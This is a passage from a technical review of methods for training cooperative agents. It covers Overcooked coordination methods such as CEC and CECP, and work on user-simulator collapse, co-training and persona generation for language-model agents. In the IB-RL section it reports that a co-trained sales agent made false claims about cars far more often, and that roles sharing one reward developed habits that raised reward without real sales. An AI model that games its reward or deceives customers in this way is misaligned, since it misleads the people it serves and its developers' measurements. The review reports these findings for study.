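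Agents from separate runs of the same method can also score well together because every run happens to produce the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained by different methods. With these partners, CEC did about as well as the population methods, so its advantage with unfamiliar partners is less clear than the first test suggests.

### Lower scores but better ratings

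Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 on Coordination Ring and 40 on Counter Circuit. CEC scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play (*p* < 0.001), although only the Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained on these layouts. E3T scored higher than both.

People nevertheless found CEC more adaptive, less frustrating and more enjoyable to play with than the other agents. Its lead over E3T in these ratings was significant for a version trained for another 100 million steps on the test layout (*p* < 0.01). CEC also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it loses points by giving way to people and going along with inefficient plans, whereas E3T focuses on the score. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether a developer values speed or a pleasant partnership more.

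It is less certain that CEC learned habits of cooperation. Gessler and colleagues, who improved self-play agents by starting their games from unfamiliar situations, describe a game in which agents fail with strangers even though the players don't need to agree on a convention. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so the second player can always work out the animal from the bulb. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because they had seen only the bulbs lit by their own partner's favourite button. An agent trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random succeeded with every partner.

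CEC's random kitchens also give an agent much wider experience, which may explain a large part of its success. The two explanations overlap, because the agent's partner is a copy of itself that behaves differently in different kitchens. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) therefore classifies varied environments as another way to produce varied partner behaviour.

### How new the test kitchens were

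The generator never reproduces a test layout exactly, but it builds its kitchens from the same five sets of walls. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) object that this amounts to training on variants of the test. In a preliminary experiment, they retrained CEC agents and tested them in 32 other kitchens, made by mirroring, rotating and squeezing a few base layouts. The agents averaged 0.46 points per game, or about one soup every 43 games at 20 points per soup.

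Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained their own agents on layouts that did not borrow from the test kitchens, and those agents also did badly. The best method, PAIRED, in which a second network learns to design the training layouts, averaged 19.9 points in the 32 kitchens and 13.1 on the five standard layouts. An agent with the same type of network scored 217 on the standard layouts when it trained on them directly. With unfamiliar partners, the PAIRED agent was often only slightly better than an agent that moved at random. One difficulty was that about a quarter of the randomly generated training kitchens were impossible to complete, which CEC's generator avoids.

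The choice of training kitchens also matters. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) trained agents on layouts selected from 6,000 generated ones and tested them with a human proxy on five new layouts. Selecting layouts by the agent's score worked better than selecting them by regret, an estimate of how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. Any selection rule is limited to the kinds of kitchen the generator makes.

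### Adding partners to varied kitchens

In a first attempt to vary the partners too, Jha and colleagues trained CEC agents with partners that acted at random half of the time, as in E3T. The average score on the five standard layouts fell from 130.5 to 28.2. The agents were still learning slowly when training ended, and Jha and colleagues suspect the agents needed larger networks and more time. Random moves are also a poor substitute for partners with consistent habits.

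Zhang and colleagues, whose 2026 paper also measured the diversity of Fictitious Co-Play's partners, succeeded with Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). The method has two stages:

1. Train six agents separately by self-play on kitchens from Jha and colleagues' generator. Keep an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of each, which makes 18 partners.
2. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with them, drawing both a partner and a kitchen at random for each episode.

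The new agent has an additional task, which is to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen so far and its own chosen action. The next state also depends on what the partner does, so the agent can predict it well only by anticipating the partner. Training maximises

*J* − λ*L*,

where *J* is the average score over partners and kitchens, *L* is the prediction error and λ sets the weight of the prediction task.

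The second stage is useful only if the partners still behave differently after training on many kitchens, and Zhang and colleagues found that they do. For example, when holding an onion in the bottom-left corner of Coordination Ring, some partners prefer to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others prefer to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one.

Eight agents trained as CECP partners averaged 0.30 over the five standard layouts on the researchers' measure of how differently partners act. A Fictitious Co-Play population averaged about the same (0.31), and CoMeDi's deliberately incompatible partners averaged more (0.43). In Coordination Ring, however, the CECP partners differed less than the Fictitious Co-Play ones (0.25 against 0.38), so training in varied kitchens may have removed some conventions there.

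Results from a second game show that the remaining conventions can hurt performance. The game has two goals, and two agents earn a reward only if they both reach the same goal and stay there. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents failed when the goals moved to new positions. CEC agents handled the new positions but did worse with a new partner. When both the positions and the partner were new, CEC agents earned about half as much as CECP agents.

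### CECP with people

In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average score on the five standard layouts when agents from different training runs played together. It outscored CEC, which also hadn't trained on those layouts, and five methods that had trained separately on each one: self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi, MEP (which rewards partners for rare actions) and PACE (which rewards an agent for identifying its partner). CECP also did best with human proxies built from Carroll and colleagues' recordings. On 100 newly generated kitchens, the agents trained on single layouts failed, and CECP again outscored CEC.

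Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people and assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one 200-step game with each of six agents, including agents trained with every method above except self-play. CECP scored significantly higher on average than every other agent. With 73 games per agent, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two averages extends about a third of a standard deviation of individual scores in each direction, so CECP's observed lead over each agent must have been at least about that large. The true difference could be much smaller or larger. People also rated CECP the most adaptive agent, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

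The study left out E3T, the only agent that had outscored CEC with human partners on the same two layouts in the earlier study, so it doesn't show whether CECP would beat E3T.

CECP seems to adapt partly by estimating its partner's skill. The researchers could tell from its network activity whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint, and they became more accurate as the game went on. The same test did not work on CEC. In one situation, the nearer pot holds one onion and the farther pot holds two. With a skilled partner, CECP tends to put its onion in the nearer pot, since the partner can be expected to add the last one. With a beginner, it more often walks to the farther pot and completes that soup itself. For human partners, the network's estimate of skill loosely matched their self-reported experience.

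### Separating the gains and counting the cost

When paired with people, agents trained in varied kitchens (CEC) scored higher than agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play's varied partners, and agents trained with both varied kitchens and varied partners (CECP) scored higher still. How much the varied partners contributed is unknown, because CECP also adds a prediction task. Removing that task clearly lowered CECP's scores with other artificial agents, so part of its lead over CEC probably comes from prediction. Training a CEC agent with the prediction task but no partner population would help to separate the two effects.

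CECP, which combines both kinds of variety, takes more training than CEC. Each CECP agent trains for 3 billion steps, so six partners and the final agent need 21 billion, seven times as many as a single CEC agent. Each stage took about a day on a GPU cluster. But CEC and CECP need to train only once for a whole family of kitchens. The table shows how many agents each method must train, assuming six partners wherever a method uses a population.

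| Method | What varies | Agents trained for one kitchen | Agents trained for 100 kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Nothing | 1 | 100 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Partners | 7 | 700 |
| CEC | Kitchens | 1 | 1 |
| CECP | Partners and kitchens | 7 | 7 |

The saving depends on the new kitchens resembling those in training. CECP uses the same generator as CEC, so Ruhdorfer and colleagues' objection also applies to it. CECP's results on the standard layouts do not show that it could cook in a kitchen with unfamiliar walls.

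## Simulator collapse in language-model agents: verbalized sampling and population co-training

Nobody has a program that can generate customer-service callers the way existing programs can generate millions of simulated kitchens. Conversational agents usually train with a single language model playing the user. In 2026, several groups of researchers measured how much this narrows what agents learn and tried two remedies: drawing more varied replies from a frozen simulator, and continuing to train the simulators along with the agent.

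### One simulator at two temperatures

*LOGIGEN* describes a system that generates customer-service tasks for training agents. The agent has to bring a database to the correct final state, for example by cancelling the right booking, and its reward depends on how close the database comes to that state. The agent cannot earn reward by impressing a judge, but it can still learn which questions make its particular simulator reveal more information than a real customer would.

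The two DeepSeek-V3.2 simulators it compared differed only in temperature, which was 0.1 for one and 1.0 for the other. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and a temperature of *T* makes the probability of each candidate proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), where *p* is its original probability. If three candidate words have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power, which gives the first word more than 99.999% of the total. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 52%, 28% and 20%.

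Both agents started from the same Qwen model, and the low-temperature one reached a higher training reward sooner. Its scores on τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, stayed high throughout training when DeepSeek played the user in the tests, as it had in training. With GPT-4.1 as the user, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or rose, and it eventually overtook the low-temperature agent.

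This comparison shows that removing variety does harm. It is weaker evidence that adding variety helps, because the model is already mode-collapsed at its ordinary temperature of 1.

Agents can also adapt to one model within a family. In an experiment from *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), one agent trained with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the retail customer and another with the larger gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the tasks, each agent beat the other when tested with its own training simulator, by 3.9 points with the smaller model and 8.8 with the larger. The evidence is weak because the researchers trained each agent only once and tested it on 34 tasks, and which simulator produced the better agent also depended on when training stopped.

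### A formula for the loss

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, derive an exact expression for what an agent loses when it moves from its training simulator to other users:

training score − later score = Cov(*R*, 1 − *w*).

Here *R* is the agent's reward for a training conversation, and *w* is the probability of the user's side of that conversation with the later users, divided by its probability with the simulator. Cov is covariance, which is positive if *R* tends to be high where 1 − *w* is high. An agent therefore loses the most reward when its highest-reward training conversations are ones the later users would seldom have.

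The booking agent's strategy X, which asks for everything at once, succeeds with 90% of quick users and 20% of wary ones. If the simulator plays a quick user 95% of the time and real users are evenly split, *w* is 0.5/0.95 = 0.526 for a quick user and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for a wary one. Because 1 − *w* averages zero over the training conversations, the covariance is just the average of *R* × (1 − *w*):

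0.95 × 0.90 × 0.474 + 0.05 × 0.20 × (−9) = 0.315.

This is the 31.5-point gap between X's success rate in training (86.5%) and its success rate with people (55%). Strategy Y succeeds equally often with both kinds of user, so its covariance is zero and its success rate doesn't drop with people.

The formula holds only if the simulator gives some probability to everything that the later users may say. Wang and colleagues state the reverse condition, that the later users give some probability to everything the simulator may say, but a language model sampled at an ordinary temperature satisfies both. However, the simulator may give a behaviour so little probability that it never appears in training, and the developer then cannot estimate the loss.

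A developer can reduce the loss by making the simulator behave more like people, which keeps *w* near 1, or by training a policy that performs about equally well with every kind of user.

### Asking the simulator for several replies

Verbalized sampling is a way to prompt a language model for more varied output without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues designed it to counter the mode collapse they trace to raters' preference for typical text. That preference acts like a low temperature applied to whole replies. In the earlier example, it raises each reply's probability to the power 3.5, which among equally good replies is equivalent to a temperature of 1/3.5, or about 0.29.

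Raising the temperature to 3.5 might seem to cancel this. But temperature acts on each word separately, so a high setting also lets in words that make no sense. Verbalized sampling leaves the temperature alone and changes the request. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to some requests is itself varied:

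| Request | Most typical response |
|---|---|
| "Tell a joke about coffee" | The best-known coffee joke |
| "Tell 5 jokes about coffee" | Five related jokes, all treated as equally likely |
| "Tell 5 jokes with their probabilities" | A range of jokes, weighted roughly as the raw model would weight them |

To use this in a simulator, the developer asks for several possible user replies at each turn and draws one according to the stated probabilities. Suppose an agent asks a simulated user to donate part of a $2 payment to a children's charity. A made-up list for that turn might be:

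| Possible reply | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| "Sure, I'd be happy to help." | 40% |
| "How much of it reaches the children?" | 25% |
| "Maybe ten cents." | 15% |
| "Money is tight, so not today." | 15% |
| "I don't trust charities." | 5% |

The wider range of replies also gives GRPO more to learn from. It learns nothing from a group of conversations that all earn the same reward, which can happen if every user agrees immediately. If a simulator gives the first reply 95% of the time, all eight users will give that reply in 66% of groups. With the list above, that happens in about one in 1,500 groups.

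In creative writing, verbalized sampling made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and more capable models gained more. In simulated donation dialogues, some models using it behaved as much like people as a model fine-tuned for the purpose did. In one example, the simulated user pleads poverty, offers ten cents, then keeps the whole $2 because groceries are expensive. Asking for too many replies at once lowered their quality, so Zhang and colleagues usually asked for about five.

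The stated probabilities are the model's guesses and are not tied to how often real users behave in each way. When a model in the study listed US states, it gave South Dakota a probability of 11%, which is probably higher than the share of people who would name it.

Asking for probabilities may also add little variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the possible answers. On a set of simple questions, with up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request reached 89.8% coverage. Asking for probabilities as well lowered this to 84.3%, and the original verbalized sampling prompt reached only 68.6%. With a small Llama model, the three figures were 88.6%, 89.8% and 79.2%. Most of the variety seems to come from asking for a list, although a simulator still needs some weights for choosing among the replies.

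Drawing a new sample at every turn can also make a simulated user incoherent. The model can take the earlier conversation into account, but nothing fixes what kind of person it is playing, so the user may be trusting in one message and suspicious in the next. This resembles the averaged Overcooked partner, which chose a new direction at every step. Giving each simulated user one persona for the whole conversation produces variety between users rather than within a single user.

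### More words, fewer ideas

Language models can vary their wording while repeating similar content. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a language model talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic or task. They turned each block of ten rounds into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how far the conversation had moved from its starting point, on a scale where 0 means the vector's direction has not changed. The models kept using new words, but the average distance in the last 500 rounds was only 0.192. In a separate comparison matched for topic and length, human discussions on Reddit ranged more widely than the models' by 0.140.

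Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen changes, and none reliably produced broader conversations that still made sense. Raising Phi-4's temperature from 0 to 2 made its vocabulary 36 times as large, but its conversations' distance from their starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02, possibly because the text was so random that every block had much the same meaning, or none. New personas did not help, and neither did mixing models from different companies, so simulator ensembles built that way may not produce broader conversations.

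Rewarding the models for diversity made separate conversations differ more. But when the researchers read the transcripts, they found repetitive and often nonsensical strings that differed between conversations. A developer who rewards simulated users only for being different could get the same result, much as a large entropy bonus in Overcooked produces partners that act at random.

These results also complicate the view that raters' preferences cause mode collapse. The narrowing persisted in model versions with weaker safety training, and a similar pattern appeared when a single model talked to itself. Kong and colleagues suspect that a model reinforces whatever themes already dominate the text it is continuing. However, those versions had still been trained on human ratings in the ordinary way, so the experiment does not rule out raters' preferences as a cause.

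The findings apply only partly to user simulators. Most of these tests ran for 200 rounds, but a training conversation is far shorter, and each simulated user starts with a different goal. The thirteen changes also did not include verbalized sampling. Whether it helps an agent is a separate question, and answering it requires training agents with it.

### Two remedies tested on agents

Yu and colleagues, who named simulator collapse, compared two remedies with a baseline agent trained by reinforcement learning with one frozen simulator. In the first remedy, the simulator stayed frozen but chose its replies by verbalized sampling. In the second, co-training, the agent trained with a population of simulators that were also learning.

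The researchers used three benchmarks. In Persuasion for Good, the agent tries to persuade someone to donate to charity. In τ²-bench, it helps customers of a shop, an airline or a telephone company while following the company's rules. CooperBench tests whether two coding agents can work together on the same software, so the simulated partner is a colleague.

Verbalized sampling raised success with held-out simulators by up to 9% over the baseline, and co-training raised it by up to 14%. A study with people found a similar gain. Both methods also preserved variety in the agent's own behaviour, which training with a single simulator had reduced.

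The paper's abstract reports these figures but omits the results for each benchmark, the size and design of the human study, the formal statement of collapse, and the simulators' rewards. "Up to" marks the best case, so the typical gain may be much smaller. The percentages could also be either percentage points or relative to the baseline, so a 14% gain from a 50% baseline could mean 64% or 57%.

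Even so, the human study makes this one of the most relevant experiments on conversational agents. Suh and colleagues had trained an assistant with a role-playing simulator and found that people liked it no better than the untrained one. Yu and colleagues' result suggests that varied simulators may be enough, even without being fitted to human data. The strength of this evidence depends on the missing details, including whether the trainable simulators began from models that had learned from human conversations.

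It is also unclear which part of co-training helped, because the method both adds simulators and lets them learn. Separating the two effects would require a population of frozen simulators. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a study of agents that haggle over a price, recommends a test of this kind, in which several models or earlier versions of the agent replace the single fixed opponent.

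### What to reward a simulated user for

Once a simulator can learn, its reward determines what kind of user it simulates. In the booking example, suppose half of real users are quick and half are wary, and the simulator can change the proportion of each that it simulates. The agent chooses among X, Y and the policy that asks a question first, which succeeds with 87% of quick users and 67% of wary ones.

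| What the simulator's reward measures | Simulated users become | Best policy in training | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's success | All quick | X | 55% |
| The agent's failure | All wary | Y | 70% |
| Resemblance to real users | Half quick, half wary | Asks first | 77% |

Rewarding the simulator for the agent's success makes the task easier and teaches the agent the worst policy of the three. Rewarding it for the agent's failure helps protect against disastrous outcomes, but also discourages the agent from finding out what kind of user it is dealing with. Rewarding it for resembling real users works best, provided the developer can measure the resemblance.

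### Training both sides of a sales call

Wang and colleagues chose the third kind of reward for a telephone sales agent. The agent calls someone who has shown interest in a car and tries to get permission to continue on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. Both the agent and the simulated customer started from models fine-tuned on about 50,000 real sales calls. Their method, IB-RL (Isolated Bilateral Reinforcement Learning), then trained the two together:

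1. The agent and the customer hold several conversations based on the same customer profile, which includes a budget, a personality and a list of concerns.
2. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scores each conversation twice. It scores the agent mainly on the outcome and the customer on how realistic and rational its behaviour is.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the average for the same role and the same profile.
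4. It updates each network using only that network's own messages.

"Isolated" refers to the last three steps, which keep the two roles' learning separate. When the researchers removed this separation and gave both roles the same reward, the roles developed habits that raised the reward without improving sales, as in the first row of the table above. The share of test customers who agreed at least once in three calls fell from 89.6% to 38.0%.

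In a second variant, each role kept its own reward, but the algorithm compared every score with a joint average across both roles. During normal training, the customer's reward rose to about 0.85 while the agent's stayed around 0.3. With a joint average of roughly 0.58, almost every conversation would count as a failure for the agent and a success for the customer, regardless of what either did. This variant reached 78.8%.

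Training can also become unstable when two learners keep adapting to each other. The researchers therefore updated the customer half as often as the agent and with a learning rate one-tenth as large. In 30% of cases, they paired one side with an earlier version of the other, as in AlphaStar's league. Without both precautions, the agent's reward collapsed after about 25 rounds of training and its messages became repetitive templates.

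In the main test, GPT-5.5 played 500 new customers, and each agent called every customer three times. The published results give the share of customers who agreed in at least one, at least two and all three calls. The last column shows the average of these three figures, which equals the success rate per call. All the agents have 9 billion parameters.

| Training of the sales agent | Customer agreed at least once | Success per call |
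|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real calls only | 62.8% | 29.9% |
| With the fine-tuned customer, frozen | 78.8% | 42.9% |
| With DeepSeek V4 Pro, frozen | 84.6% | 52.9% |
| With three frozen models | 64.2% | 31.5% |
| IB-RL | 89.6% | 58.9% |

The most informative comparison is between IB-RL and the agent trained with the frozen fine-tuned customer. Both agents trained with a customer of the same size that had learned from the same calls, but IB-RL's customer kept learning, which raised success per call by 16 points. An agent trained with a frozen but stronger customer, DeepSeek V4 Pro, came within 6 points of IB-RL, so much of this gain was available without co-training. The difference between IB-RL and the DeepSeek-trained agent was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002), though the test accounts for variation between calls and customers but not between training runs.

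The agent that trained with three frozen models did worse than agents that trained with one. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with the other two models interfered with what the agent learned from DeepSeek, and conclude that variety cannot replace a partner that changes gradually. But this agent did barely better than imitation alone, which suggests that it failed to learn, not that it learned one simulator's habits. The MUST restaurant agent learned well from four frozen simulators, so Wang and colleagues' result shows that adding frozen simulators can fail, but not that it usually does.

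IB-RL also led to more false claims in the smaller model. With 4 billion parameters, the IB-RL agent persuaded 53.4% of customers at least once, compared with 37.2% for an agent trained with a frozen customer of the same size, but its false-claim rate was 28.6%, compared with 9.7%. A simulated customer cannot check claims about a car, so training may have done little to discourage false ones. The larger IB-RL agent had a false-claim rate of 8.5%, lower than agents trained with either single frozen customer.

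### Bargaining with strangers

The second task, Deal-or-No-Deal, needs no judge. Two players divide books, hats and balls, and each knows only their own point values for the items. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Here the models started without any training on human negotiations, and each side's reward was the points it scored. The table shows how often 9-billion-parameter agents reached a deal in 1,000 test scenarios.

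| Agent trained with | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Its training partner | A copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, frozen | 79.4% | 59.6% | 89.7% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, frozen | 88.4% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| IB-RL, first agent | 94.8% | 98.4% | 97.4% | 71.9% |
| IB-RL, second agent | 92.9% | 92.7% | 97.4% | 70.6% |

The agent trained with a frozen Qwen model failed as expected, dropping 30 points when paired with DeepSeek. The agent trained with DeepSeek did not show this failure, and it did slightly better with GLM-5.2, which it had not trained with, than with DeepSeek. It did poorly with a copy of itself, which Wang and colleagues count as evidence that it had learned to exploit DeepSeek, but two hard bargainers may fail to agree for other reasons. A strong frozen partner seems to have caused much less overfitting than a weak one.

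Both IB-RL agents beat the DeepSeek-trained agent with GLM-5.2 without giving more away. With failed negotiations counted as zero, they averaged 56% and 63% of the points they would have earned by taking every item, compared with 52% for the DeepSeek-trained agent.

The two agents also adapted to each other, reaching agreement in 97.4% of their negotiations together but only about 71% when each played a copy of itself. Like Overcooked agents that train together, they had settled on shared conventions, but they could still negotiate with unfamiliar partners.

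### How far the simulators can drift

A trainable simulator can become less like a person as it adapts to the agent. Even frozen language models playing users often drift from their personas and contradict what they said earlier, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues report in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. They propose measures of consistency, including whether each message fits the persona and whether it fits the earlier messages, and use them to improve the simulators. This would help with users who change character mid-conversation, but a simulated customer can be perfectly consistent and still behave unlike any real customer.

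IB-RL has two direct protections against drift. A penalty keeps the simulated customer close to its starting version, which was trained on real calls, and the customer's reward depends on a realism score. The penalty preserves human behaviour only as well as the starting version captured it. In Deal-or-No-Deal, the starting models had not been trained on human negotiations, so the penalty could not keep them close to human bargaining. The realism score comes from a language model, which may rate behaviour as realistic merely because it is typical.

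One of the researchers' measurements suggests that the customer may have drifted. During training, they regularly tested the sales agent with a fixed copy of the customer fine-tuned on real calls. The agent's success rate with this copy rose and then fell, while an agent trained only with a frozen customer improved and levelled off. Wang and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the agent was adapting to a changing partner instead of memorising a fixed one. However, the fixed copy was closest to the recordings of real people, so the fall could equally mean that the trained customer had become less like them and the agent had adapted to it.

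The researchers also report that the customer's messages changed substantially during training (average similarity of 0.74 between early and late versions) and then settled (similarity of 0.86 among the late ones). They take this as evidence that the customer explored different kinds of behaviour. It shows that the customer changed over time, but not how much simulated customers varied at any one stage or whether real customers behave in those ways.

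The test with GPT-5.5 cannot settle the matter, because GPT-5.5 was also simulating a customer and no real customers took part. Its instructions included a scoring system in which, for example, asking for contact again after a clear refusal lowered the customer's willingness by 0.12. Two people checked 200 of the conversations, and each agreed with the recorded outcome in 92% of them, so the simulated customers' words usually matched the recorded decisions.

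Yu and colleagues train the agent with a population of simulators, which makes it harder for the agent to form a private convention with any one of them. This gives less protection if all the simulators drift in the same direction, as they might if they shared a reward that favoured easy conversations. The study with people is therefore the most important evidence that the simulators remained useful.

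Another way to avoid drift is to improve the simulator first and then freeze it. Phan and colleagues did this, using human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour to improve the simulator that proved a better trainer than GPT-5.5. They did not compare it with a co-trained population, so it is unclear which approach would work better with people.

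## Varied personas for one simulator: Persona Policies

A developer can also make a simulator more varied without retraining it, by giving it a different persona for each conversation. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such method, Persona Policies. A program writes the personas, and an automated search improves the program by comparing the simulated users with real ones. The researchers trained an agent on the resulting conversations and tested it with people.

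### Why a list of personas adds little

The simplest approach is to ask a language model for ten personas in one request and give each to the simulator in turn. Chopra and colleagues tried this on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, with a Qwen model playing the customer. They measured coverage, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a group of simulated users spans the behaviour of real ones. The ten listed personas scored 0.100, and ten personas from the improved program scored 0.602. With two other models as the customer, the listed personas scored somewhat higher (0.197 and 0.261), but still far below those from the program (0.548 and 0.608). On a set of programming tasks, adding the listed personas lowered coverage from 0.574 to 0.347.

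Personas can lack variety when a model writes them. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for "diverse personas" typically produces a population clustered around stereotypes. Even when the personas differ, the simulator can play them in much the same way. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) reports that simulators given personas from PersonaHub, a very large public collection, still collapsed to similar behaviour. In one retail comparison, the default simulator averaged 55 words per message, while real customers averaged 9. Giving the simulator a persona, such as a busy nurse, doesn't necessarily shorten its messages.

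### A program that writes personas

The program in Persona Policies works with a list of behaviours that it can switch on or off, each with a description of both states. The initial list has four: terse, skeptical, frustrated and ambiguous. The program writes personas in two stages:

1. A language model reads the task and writes short sketches of all the users together, switching each behaviour on or off for each user.
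2. The model expands each sketch separately into instructions of roughly 150 to 250 words, which the program adds to the simulator's usual prompt.

The instructions change how the user communicates, while the user's goal and the facts of the task stay the same.

This structure did not help by itself. In the retail test above, the initial program's coverage was 0.017, lower than the simple list's. The improved programs had more specific behaviours, such as sending three fragments in a row, typing without capital letters, or answering only the agent's last question. One published set contains ten versions of a customer who wants to exchange a fleece jacket, including a commuter on a crowded train, a retired teacher squinting at a tablet, and a legal clerk at a quiet desk.

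Personas in the same set can still share a habit. The program switched off the withholding of information for five of the ten customers, but the detailed instructions tell all ten to hold back something the agent asks for. One improved program encourages this with a prompt about how the user will frustrate the agent and what information the user will "lose". An agent trained only with these customers would seldom meet one who volunteers everything. Chopra and colleagues mixed in training conversations with the default simulator, which does volunteer information.

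### Nineteen features and a classifier

To compare simulated and real users, the researchers reduce the user's side of each conversation to 19 numbers:

- Eight describe communication style, such as the average message length and the share of very short messages.
- Three describe how the user discloses information, such as how many order numbers and dates come in the first message.
- Five describe how the user handles uncertainty, such as how often they ask questions or push back.
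- Three describe reactions to problems, such as how often they express emotion or blame the agent.

A program calculates these 19 numbers by counting words and matching patterns. A classifier, a random forest of 200 decision trees, then estimates the probability that the numbers came from a person. The researchers trained it on conversations with real users and with the default simulator. With DeepSeek as the retail customer, it classified 98.8% of new conversations correctly. The human-likeness score for a set of conversations is the average of their probabilities.

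Three measures of message length (the share of very short messages, the average length and the variation in length) account for two-thirds of the classifier's total feature importance. Because the classifier was trained only on people and the default simulator, it may also classify unnatural behaviour as human when it resembles neither. On conversations based on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, the improved personas scored 0.990 for human-likeness, compared with 0.989 for actual people. Yet they matched people less well than the default simulator did in how they disclosed information and handled uncertainty.

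### Coverage of real users

The coverage score is meant to prevent the search from exploiting such gaps. It treats each conversation as a point in a space with 19 dimensions. If *F* is the set of points for the simulated users of one task and *H* the set for real users, the error is

*E* = (average distance from each point in *H* to the nearest point in *F*) + (average distance from each point in *F* to the nearest point in *H*).

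The first term is large if the simulator leaves out some kinds of real user. The second is large if it produces users unlike any real one. Coverage is then

*C* = 1 − *E*/(2*d*), or 0 if this is negative,

where *d* is the average distance between two real users.

Suppose the only feature is message length, and three real users write 4, 10 and 16 words per message. The distances between them are 6, 6 and 12, so *d* = 8. The table compares four groups of simulated users.

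| Words per message | Average distance between simulated users | Error *E* | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 4, 10, 16 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 10, 40 | 24 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 40, 50, 60 | 13.3 | 64 | 0 |

The third group is the most varied, but its coverage is half that of the first group, which has no variety. The 40-word user resembles no real user and leaves the 16-word user without a close match. The last group is also more varied than the real users, but its coverage is zero.

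Coverage does not measure whether the simulator produces each kind of user in the right proportion. If nine real users in ten write 4 words and one writes 16, a simulator with those shares reversed still gets a perfect score, because every real user exactly matches a simulated one and vice versa. *Mine, Sample, Render* defines coverage more simply, as the percentage of clusters of real users that contain at least one simulated user, but this definition has the same limitation. In the booking example, a simulator that produces quick users 95% of the time would cover both the quick and the wary cluster, but training with it would still favour strategy X.

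Measures of the whole distribution also account for how often each behavior occurs. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) uses this approach to compare real and simulated users. Chopra and colleagues similarly calculated how much the real and simulated distributions of each feature overlap. Averaged over the 19 features, the overlap was 79% for Persona Policies and 56% for the default simulator.

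Some of the coverage comparisons are uneven because the groups of conversations differ in size, and larger groups can cover more. In retail, the simulated users scored 0.602, close to the 0.614 for real people, but the simulated score comes from groups of ten conversations and the human score from groups of three. In the two datasets where the human groups also had ten conversations, real people scored 0.694 and 0.700, and the improved personas scored 0.609 and 0.533. The default simulator had only one conversation per task, so the list of ten personas is a fairer baseline.

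### Variety without a human reference

Paglieri and colleagues also used an automated search to improve a persona-writing program, but they scored the personas for variety. They measured how widely the personas' questionnaire answers spread over the possible range and did not compare them with people. They aimed to stress-test products, for which a rare user may matter more than a typical one.

They later compared 100 of these personas with 1,000 people who had taken a standard personality test. The personas covered 62.9% of the human range of answers, versus 54.1% for personas from a program that a frontier language model had written to produce diverse personas, and 51.5% for personas based on US population statistics. Only 2% of the new personas fell outside the human range. Seeking variety can therefore make simulated people more like real ones when the simulator starts with very little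 variety. The personas still covered less of the range than a separate group of real people, who covered 91.1%, and questionnaire answers do not show how someone would behave in a long conversation with an agent.

### The search

Persona Policies searches for better programs by repeatedly editing existing ones. In each round, a Gemini model receives an existing program, its scores and a written critique of its most and least humanlike conversations. The model then rewrites parts of the program, such as the list of behaviours or the prompts. The new program generates personas for five training tasks, and a simulator plays each one in a conversation with a fixed agent.

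The program's score is a weighted average of human-likeness and coverage. During the search, the number of personas per task rises from 5 to 8 and then 10, and the weight shifts towards coverage. An archive keeps the best program at each combination of human-likeness and coverage, so a program with an unusual strength remains available as the basis for a better one. After at most 70 rounds, the researchers choose the program that scores highest on tasks set aside for this purpose.

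The result did not depend on starting with difficult users. When the initial behaviours were polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient, the search reached 0.70 coverage, compared with 0.62 from the original list.

A second check replaced the 19 features with embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of the user's messages. Human-likeness was again high, at 0.70. But the embeddings separated people so sharply from every simulator, including the improved personas, that the two-sided coverage measure was no longer informative, so the researchers used only the distances from real users to simulated ones. On this easier measure, coverage was higher for the improved personas (0.56) than for the default simulator (0.46).

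### What likeness can miss

In a blinded test, 16 people read a total of 87 retail conversations and judged whether each customer was a human or a bot. They labelled the Persona Policies customers human 80.4% of the time, about as often as real customers (80.0%) and much more often than the default simulator (46.5%, *p* < 0.001). But their instructions said that people may write casually, vaguely or emotionally and that bots may be too cooperative, formal or polished. The search had changed these same qualities, so the instructions may have helped its customers pass as human.

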